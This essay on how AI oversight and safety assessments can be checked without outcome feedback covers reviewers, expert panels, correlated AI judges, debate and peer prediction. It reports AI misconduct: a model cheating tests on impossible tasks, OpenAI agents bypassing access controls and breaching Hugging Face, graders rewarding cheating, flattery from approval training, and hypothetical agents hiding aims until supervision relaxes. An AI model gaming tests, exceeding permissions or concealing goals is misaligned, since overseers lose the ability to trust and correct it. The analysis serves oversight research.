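Even the tasks at the top of the table require some human judgment. A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows, but a person has to decide whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Tests cover only the behavior somebody thought to test, and a model can sometimes pass them without solving the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite a result that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when the coding task was impossible. Cheating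 is easy to recognize on impossible tasks because no honest attempt can pass, but on a solvable task a dishonest pass looks the same as an honest one.

In code review, the same piece of work can provide good feedback on one judgment and poor feedback on another. A programmer learns within minutes whether a new function passes its tests. Learning whether it is easy to change can take two years, and by then the reviewer who approved it may have left the team. The records of later changes usually contain this information, so a company could match them to old reviews and score its reviewers.

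In medicine, different people often have different parts of the feedback. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives the example of a system that checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain. A radiologist corrects individual reports, the system's designers watch for a decline in its performance over many scans, and a compliance officer may act on reports from patients.

A further problem for people who audit AI agents is that nearly all of the agents' actions are fine. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that this makes it hard for auditors to stay attentive. It also slows their learning. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and an auditor reads 200 a day, they will come across a harmful one about once every 50 working days.

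### Why safety assessments lack feedback

Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned with the last row of the table. In their example, a developer gathers evidence about a new model and combines it into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model.

Giving a very capable model the chance to do serious harm would be too dangerous, so developers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the model, and judge how relevant each one is. They also can't expect a verifier to make that judgment for them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that some restricted properties of a system may be easy to verify, but that computational limits make a general procedure for certifying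 alignment in open-ended use unlikely.

Developers also have to combine the results, and can go badly wrong doing so even if every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each paper reports a test that a scheming model would pass half the time. If the tests are independent, the model's chance of passing all ten is about 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and a scheming model would then pass every test, its chance of passing all ten is about 1 in 10.

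Most sciences correct such mistakes eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on little evidence, that light waves travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give up the idea, and the delay did no great harm. But if a developer wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe, the model may cause harm before anyone discovers the mistake.

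A run of good outcomes is also weak evidence that the next release will be safe. If a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Those models were weaker than the next one, which may therefore be riskier than any of them. Decisions to hold a model back produce no outcome to check them against. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company put a large training run on hold because of misalignment in its unreleased models, according to an interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. If OpenAI never releases the resulting model, nobody will learn whether it would have done harm, just as nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done.

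The argument has less force for current models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' written reasoning reveals their intentions or their behavior is obviously deceptive. Many failures are also small enough to survive and learn from. The argument concerns models that could conceal their aims or do irreversible damage. For those models, it seems right to measure confidence by something other than past releases.

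### What training on approval does to a reviewer's record

A developer might hope to rely on reviewers who have proved good at catching errors. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 research conclusions, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer recognizes the flaws in 90 of the wrong conclusions and misses them in the other ten. Someone who knows the answers checks her work and finds that she catches 90% of errors.

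The developer then trains the system to produce conclusions that she approves. Training discourages the flaws she recognizes, but not the ones she misses. It may even encourage those, if they make a conclusion look more impressive:

| Per 1,000 conclusions | Before training | After, if hidden flaws stay as common | After, if hidden flaws become more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ones she rejects | 90 | 9 | 9 |
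| Wrong ones she approves | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Share of errors she catches | 90% | 47% | 23% |

At least as many errors get past the reviewer as before, although the system seems to her to have improved tenfold because she now rejects nine conclusions instead of 90. Her 90% was correct when it was measured, but it applied to a mix of errors that has since changed, partly because of her own approvals.

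The shoppers' first ratings of chatbots are a real example of approval that lost its value once training had rewarded it.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why a reviewer's record on human work may not apply to AI work. An AI agent can make mistakes that few people would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer may not think to check for such mistakes. She may also have far more work to read, and some arguments may eventually be too difficult for her to understand.

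A new audit of the trained system's work would show how much the judge's accuracy has fallen, but only if someone knows the correct answers. On tasks where no one does, she could keep approving flawed work even though her earlier record was excellent.

### Can agreement between experts replace outcomes?

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* is more hopeful about tasks without a verifier. Robbie Goldfarb and colleagues at the company Forum AI write that medicine, law and intelligence analysis arguably include important tasks that meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. They ask experts how they judge AI systems' answers, turn their reasoning into written standards, and build AI judges that apply the standards at scale.

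Their claim is plausible for some tasks in each profession. A lawyer who predicts whether a court will grant a request finds out soon, but one who says a contract is enforceable may never find out, because most contracts never go to court. A radiologist may learn within days whether a patient was bleeding, while a physician who advises a 40-year-old on diet won't learn whether the advice prevented a heart attack at 70. Intelligence analysts could get good feedback if their agencies scored precise, dated forecasts, as the IARPA tournament did.

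Overseeing AI in a profession is a different task from practising it. A doctor may get excellent feedback on her own patients but none on whether a chatbot's advice to strangers was sound. Her medical knowledge will help her spot some errors, but she can't tell from experience how many she misses.

Goldfarb and colleagues tested their method on AI systems' answers about the news. Two experts who had not helped to write the standards sorted about 150 cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and flagged those under state control. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

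α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts scored 0.83 on the type of source, 0.69 on state control, 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, and 0.65 on which way it leaned. The last score was slightly below the researchers' minimum of 0.67.

The α of 0.69 is less worrying than it looks, because few of the sources were state-controlled. If both experts flagged the same five sources out of 150, and each flagged two more that the other didn't, they would agree on 146 sources (97%), but α would be only 0.70. This is because α discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when both experts rarely flag anything.

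An AI judge tuned to match the experts then reproduced their consensus well. Its F1 score was 0.81 for the type of source and 0.97 for state control. The maximum is 1, and a high score means the judge finds most of the right cases and raises few false alarms.

All these figures measure agreement, which puts an upper limit on the experts' accuracy but no useful lower limit. If two experts agree on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right about each of the rest, so their average accuracy can't exceed 95%. But it could be as low as 5% if they are both wrong whenever they agree.

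This hardly matters for judging the type of source, because whether a citation leads to a journal article is mostly a question of definition, and experts who apply the definition correctly are right. It matters much more for judging whether a source is trustworthy, because experts who share a prejudice against an outlet could agree perfectly and be wrong. A test against outcomes might check how often claims in highly rated sources turn out to be false. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and they leave checking factual claims to later work.

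Two AI coding agents that devised their own standards agreed with the experts about bad sources less than the judge did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.79 and the agents scored 0.30 and 0.03. This is good evidence that models don't arrive at the experts' standards unaided, but the comparison didn't test whether those standards identify the sources that mislead people.

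Like the formulas Goldberg fitted to clinical psychologists' judgments, the AI judge may be more consistent than the experts, but it will repeat any mistake they share, and in far more cases than they could have judged themselves.

### When human judgment is the standard

Another reply is that, on questions of human values, there is nothing else to check human judgment against. If the question is what people want an AI system to do, their considered judgment is the answer. An AI system could not be acting on human values if nobody endorsed its conduct, however well it argued.

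This is right about one part of many oversight tasks. A patient can decide whether an extra year of life is worth a painful treatment, and a doctor has no authority to correct that preference. But the patient also needs to know how painful the treatment is and how likely it is to work, and people can be wrong about both. The decision to release a model has the same two parts. The public may decide that a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not, but that decision doesn't change the actual chance.

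Human judgment has no special authority on questions of fact. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people and AI on a range of oversight tasks. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and simply combining their judgments improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had better results on fact-checking, where using the AI's confidence to decide whether to rely on it or on people worked better than relying on either alone. In both cases, the researchers needed known answers to find out whether people helped.

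Even on questions of value, somebody has to decide which human judgments count. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became so flattering that the company had to withdraw an update (*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*). Each thumbs-up was a real human judgment, but only of one reply, made on the spot.

People also disagree with each other and judge inconsistently. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list contested values and biased, context-sensitive judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision. If someone approves a reply when it comes with a confident explanation but rejects the same reply without one, her approval is a poor guide to what she values.

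Human judgment is therefore a plausible standard for what an AI system should aim at, especially if people stand by their judgments after seeing the consequences. Judgments tested this way still require feedback, because people have to see what the consequences were.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Feedback can be missing even when the outcome is as simple as the time a task takes. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers to do 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, the researchers chose at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

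Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, although they had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and believed after the study that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

These developers had excellent feedback on whether their code worked, and they recorded how long each task took, but they couldn't observe how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. Each did only about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI, and the tasks varied too much in difficulty for anyone to notice a 19% difference. The researchers could estimate it only by pooling all the tasks, and even then the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%.

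AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown itself is out of date. METR, the research organization that ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

This time, the researchers' own feedback was selective. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

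Selective task submission can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of 100 equally long tasks and 90% on the other 30, and developers submit only the 70. The trial will find a saving of 10%, although the true average is 34%. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup and very weak evidence of its size. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with AI, for example in how much documentation they wrote, so even accurate time measurements would provide little information about maintainability.

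Surveys avoid this selection of tasks but bring back the original problem. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the trial to distrust their impressions, though METR notes that their work may also differ. Of the seven people with the most extreme estimates, two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

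### Incidents that somebody found

The table's last row has some feedback, because AI systems have failed in ways that developers could study. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. Most occurred in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

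In response to these incidents, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. So trial and error can correct safety assessments to some extent, as it has other sciences, at least while the failures are survivable.

But a list of known incidents contains no failures that everyone missed. The 19 cases could be nearly all of the serious ones or a small fraction, and the list alone can't show which. A rough estimate would be possible if OpenAI had searched the same activity in two independent ways. If one search finds a incidents, another finds b, and m appear in both, the total is about:

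N = a × b / m

Suppose automatic monitoring had found 12 of the 19 cases and staff had found ten, with three in common. The estimated total would be 12 × 10 / 3, or 40, leaving 21 that nobody had found. The true number would probably be higher, because incidents that are easy to find by one method tend to be easy to find by the other, and some may be undetectable by either.

Tests of monitoring systems have a similar gap. OpenAI tested a new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct, and everything it missed was low-severity. This shows progress on known failures, which may be easier to catch than unknown ones.

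Graders can also give the wrong feedback. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that OpenAI's agents may have been cheating because earlier training rewarded cheating that the graders missed. If so, this is the same problem with approval as in the previous example, except that the reviewer is an AI system.

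Feedback helps only if it reaches someone who acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Outsiders may learn of incidents even later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents targeted a wiki, only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

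Ordinary conversations are a larger source of feedback. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user complained after losing all their data. The method can find problems that no one thought to test for in the laboratory, including some that users didn't seem to notice. But it starts from conversations in which users became unhappy, so it is likely to miss bad advice that pleased them.

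To learn from an incident, investigators also need to know why it happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. Without these, a developer may know that an agent failed but not which part of the safety assessment was wrong.

### No verifier is not the same as no feedback

A judge can have a verifier without getting feedback, or get feedback without having a verifier:

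| | The judge learns how earlier judgments turned out | The judge seldom or never learns |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier exists | A programmer guesses whether code works, then runs the tests | A reviewer approves code by eye, and someone else runs the tests |
| No verifier exists | A forecaster gives a chance of rain and sees the next day's weather | A committee decides whether a very capable model is safe to release |

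Tasks without verifiers therefore overlap a good deal, but not completely, with tasks in which people fail to develop skill. They overlap because a verifier is the easiest way to get quick, clear feedback. But neonatal nurses became skilled without a verifier at the bedside, and the developers in METR's trial misjudged something a clock could measure.

When a task lacks a verifier, the reason feedback is missing makes a large difference. The outcomes of maintainability judgments and much medical advice do occur, and somebody could collect them. Funders could test judgments of research ideas by paying for a random sample of the ideas their reviewers rejected, though this would be slow and expensive. Experts in these fields may have little demonstrated skill today, but organizations can collect the outcomes needed to measure it.

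The release of a model that could cause a catastrophe is different, because the most informative outcomes would be too harmful to allow. The people who assess such models may still be skilled. The experts on nuclear proliferation forecast well with almost no practice, and someone who understood scheming as well as they understood proliferation might also judge accurately. But outcomes eventually confirmed the proliferation experts' skill, whereas the assessors may have to make their most important judgment before anyone can tell whether they are skilled.

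## What to rely on when no outcome will arrive

A committee may have to decide about a new AI model before anyone can check the committee's judgment against an outcome. It can still improve that judgment in several ways, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing outcome. The committee therefore needs some way to notice if that assumption is false.

### Splitting the question into parts

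People who can't check a conclusion can often check some of the steps behind it. If a paper concludes that a model is honest, one reviewer can run its code and another can redo its statistics. But someone also has to judge whether the experiment is relevant to the conclusion, and that judgment may be as unclear as the original question. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether the next model will scheme. Most proposals for splitting up oversight assume that a person can answer each part clearly and correctly, but experts will disagree on a part like this. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established that this is true of alignment research.

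Combining the answers is harder than it looks. If a conclusion depends on eight parts and a reviewer has a 95% chance of judging each one correctly, she has only a 66% chance of judging all eight correctly, assuming her errors are independent. When the parts are uncertain and share assumptions, reviewers also have to work out how the uncertainties are related. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing which claims depend on which others. Another option is to have an AI agent pick the few most important papers, but then everyone has to trust its choice.

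An organization can test how it splits questions into parts by having one team hide errors in a body of research and another team look for them. Some of the errors should be visible only when the parts are compared, such as two sound experiments that define honesty differently. If the second team catches the errors within parts but misses these, the split has made the work easier by leaving out some of the question.

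### Ruling out wrong answers

A cardiologist who can't name a patient's illness may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use judgments of this kind to estimate how often an AI system is right. They take multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. For each question, they pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the option in that person's field. A yes gives the correct answer, while a no rules out one option. If q is the share of ruled-out options that the system avoided choosing, then:

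accuracy = (K − 1)·q − (K − 2)

The formula works because the ruled-out option is picked at random from the K − 1 wrong options, so a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). With four options, a system that chooses the ruled-out option 10% of the time must be wrong about 30% of the time, so its accuracy is about 70%.

Ruling out an option provides much less information than giving the answer. This estimate would need about 390 ruled-out options to be as precise as one based on 100 known answers. With 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time, it would need about 7,100.

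The researchers tested the method on questions with known answers and generated the specialists' replies from those answers. On medical exam questions, the estimate averaged 90.6% using enough ruled-out options to match the precision of 300 known answers, compared with 92.7% from the full answer key. On a small set of Japanese company reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from known answers, and it varied widely between runs. The researchers also used ruled-out options to guide an automated search for better ways of organizing AI agents, and the results beat hand-designed arrangements on three benchmarks.

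These tests support the arithmetic, but no human specialist took part. Suppose each specialist wrongly rejects 10% of the cases that belong to their field. With four options, a system that is right 90% of the time would then get an estimate of only about 82%. Large mistakes by the specialists would sometimes be visible, because even a system that was always wrong should avoid the ruled-out option two-thirds of the time. If a system avoids it less often than that over many questions, the specialists must be rejecting correct answers. The organizer could also put a few questions to all the specialists. If they all say no, either somebody is wrong or the correct answer isn't on the list.

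The method doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent is safe, because ruling out one answer means knowing the other. It might help investigators work out why an agent misbehaved, since each engineer can rule out the component they know.

### Agreement between judges

Polling several judges is useful if they make different mistakes. Suppose n judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one judge's error, so the panel is worth this many independent judges:

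n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent judges. A thousand would be worth just under two, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on each other.

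AI judges share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Disagreement was a more useful signal than unanimity, since the majority was right only 63% of the time when any judge dissented. Panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent judges, but Kohli simulated these panels from the same annotations that defined the right answers, which probably inflates the estimate.

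Better models don't solve this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent but less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven was worth 3.8 judges but was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. Copies of one model are the worst case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between copies of small Qwen3 models on one benchmark, which makes five judges worth barely more than one.

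Agreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose 10% of questions contain a trap that fools everyone, and each judge is right 90% of the time on the rest. A single judge is right 81% of the time. A large panel's accuracy approaches 90% but can't exceed it, because every judge is wrong on the trap questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar real case. In 82 of the 83 cases where one judging model was confidently wrong, a panel of three others gave the same wrong answer.

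Calculating ρ also requires knowing which judgments were errors. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small set of examples with trusted answers, and using it to measure both the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share. Without such a set, someone who sees five judges agree can't tell whether their agreement provides as much evidence as five independent judgments or only one.

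### Argument between opposing sides

Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't need to find the flaw in a false argument, because the opponent has a reason to point it out. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

The newest evidence comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, and each participant chose between the statements before and after reading the arguments. Accuracy started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers had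 made sure that about half of the participants held a false belief about the topic. It rose to 57.6% after the debate, so debate corrected some misconceptions but left people only a little more accurate than guessing. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false in half the cases.

Combining the participants' separate verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate added nothing.

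AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, made no clear difference for several other models, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of three copies of one model, a lone dissenting judge switched to the majority's answer 26% of the time when its own answer was right and 18% of the time when its own answer was wrong. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

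*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a different format, in which one model proposes a solution and a critic may agree or object. On programming and logic problems with known answers, this helped the weaker judge in three of five pairings of models, reducing the share of wrong solutions it approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions in advance on problems with known answers. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange, so the developer may not need a full debate.

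Human judges have a further weakness when they already know the system's answer. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and an invented language with help from a 2023 OpenAI model. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The average probability they gave its original answer rose from 53% before they talked to it to 81% afterwards. They were right 71% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had simply accepted its answers.

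Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall, and their probability estimates were less well calibrated. Reading both arguments may still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Judges should therefore record their own estimate before they see the system's answer and, if possible, never learn which answer it gave.

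Organizers can test debate on questions whose answers are already known. If they assign the true and false sides at random and the false side keeps winning, the judge is rewarding persuasion. They would need to repeat the test with each new generation of debaters, because a judge who could see through one model's arguments may not see through the next one's.

### Rewards without an outcome

Payment schemes try to give people a reason to answer carefully even though nobody will ever score them against the truth. In peer prediction, a judge earns a reward when their answer helps someone predict another judge's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it for AI models. If A is the answer of the model they are scoring and B is another model's answer, a third model estimates the probability of B before and after seeing A, and the score is:

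log P(B given A) − log P(B)

If seeing A raises the estimate from 40% to 60%, the score is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If it lowers the estimate to 20%, the score is −0.69. The idea is that an answer from someone who understands a problem can help predict what others will say about it, including their mistakes, while a made-up answer predicts very little.

When everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, no participant can gain by lying if the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues proved that this still holds approximately when beliefs differ, provided the groups are large and come from the same population. They also used the scores to retrain a model that had learned to deceive, which restored most of its lost truthfulness even though the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive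 models 5 to 20 times their size.

However, peer prediction rewards participants for reporting what they believe, whether or not it is true. Judges who share a false belief will predict each other very well, so they can earn high payments for wrong answers. The method therefore discourages lying and laziness but does not correct shared errors.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned some people to this method and others to ordinary scoring against outcomes. On questions whose outcomes became known, the two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the method for catastrophes, where feedback is slow and early signs of the outcome are hard to find.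 The results suggest that reciprocal scoring motivates effort, but forecasters can also score well by guessing the conventional view. On AI progress, that view has repeatedly been too cautious, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded people for agreeing with it.

An organization that has the resources to settle a few questions can do better by asking for forecasts on 100 questions, then picking ten at random, investigating them thoroughly and paying forecasters according to the results. Forecasters don't know which ten it will pick, so they have a reason to take care over all 100. The ten results also provide an estimate of accuracy on the other 90, which peer prediction and reciprocal scoring can't provide.

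### The premortem

Gary Klein's premortem takes much less effort. Before a team commits to a plan, the leader asks everyone to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why, and then they take turns reading out their reasons. Kahneman, who disagreed with Klein about much else, liked the method because it makes it acceptable for people to voice doubts.

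The premortem uses hindsight bias to look for problems in a plan. Fischhoff's students judged facts more relevant when they believed that the outcome those facts pointed to had happened, and a team that imagines failure may notice warning signs in the same way. In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people produced more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened. But the extra reasons aren't necessarily better, and there is little evidence that premortems improve decisions. A list of ways to fail also doesn't show how likely each one is. Teams can keep their lists and compare them with later failures. The exercise has become a formality if the lists never include the real causes or never lead to a change in plan.

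### When to use the expert, a formula, more feedback or neither

Someone who has to choose whom or what to rely on can take the following options in order and stop at the first that fits:

1. **Use the expert** if they have a good scored record on similar cases and have beaten a formula on them.
2. **Use a formula** if it has been at least as accurate as the expert on similar cases. If nobody has recorded outcomes but people know which way the main cues point, add the cues up with equal weights, as long as a mistake would be affordable.
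3. **Buy feedback first** if waiting would cost less than a likely mistake, and somebody can collect old outcomes, run a trial or build test cases with known answers.
4. **Withhold the decision** if a mistake could do irreversible harm and nobody can show that the risk is acceptably low.

Some decisions fit none of these cases because they can't wait and a mistake would be tolerable. The methods in this section are worth using for those decisions, with as small a commitment as possible and a written forecast to score later.

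Withholding a decision has consequences too. A surgeon who waits for better evidence while a patient bleeds is probably harming the patient. Withholding therefore means taking whichever option is easiest to undo. An organization also needn't withhold judgment in every case. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts that people were at least 85% confident in after a debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, though only 28% of the verdicts remained. An organization could act on those and set the others aside, but only if it could tolerate being wrong a quarter of the time.

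### Deciding whether to release an agent

Suppose a company wants to let a new AI agent work unsupervised on its customers' computers. It judges that releasing an agent with a harmful hidden aim would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one. By the same reasoning as the physician's treatment threshold, it should release the agent only if the chance that the agent has such an aim is below 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

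The company splits the question into parts. One is whether the agent stays within its permissions during ordinary tasks. A program can check this from the activity logs, so this part doesn't need expert judgment.

Another part is whether the company's reviewers would notice sabotage. They have no track record, but the company can get feedback by mixing 300 sabotaged logs with normal ones. Suppose the reviewers miss 45 of the sabotaged logs, and a simple formula that counts deletions and permission changes misses 24 with no more false alarms. The company should then use the formula and ask the reviewers to rate features the formula can't measure.

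The hardest part to judge is whether the agent has an aim that it hides during tests. Five experts study it and all conclude that it doesn't. To test how reliable their agreement is, the company has them examine 40 altered models, half of which have a planted hidden aim. They unanimously clear all 20 safe models, but also three of the 20 with a hidden aim. If the chance of a hidden aim was 5% before the experts looked, their verdict lowers it to about 0.8%, which is just good enough. If it was 10%, it falls only to about 1.6%.

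The company has no outcome it can use to choose between starting estimates of 5% and 10%. Its estimate of how often the experts miss a hidden aim is also rough, because three misses in 20 tests are consistent with a true rate from 3% to 38%, and a real hidden aim may be harder to spot than a planted one. Testing the experts on more altered models would narrow that range, and a critic could look for flaws in the tests if somebody checks its objections. But neither would settle the starting estimate or show that planted aims resemble real ones.

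The company should therefore hold off on releasing the agent unsupervised. It could let the agent work on copies of customers' files, with a person approving each change, so that most mistakes would be reversible. This would provide feedback on ordinary errors but much less on whether the agent has a hidden aim, because an agent waiting for less supervision would behave well until supervision was reduced. The company should write down in advance which findings would justify an unsupervised release, and a year without incidents under supervision shouldn't be enough.
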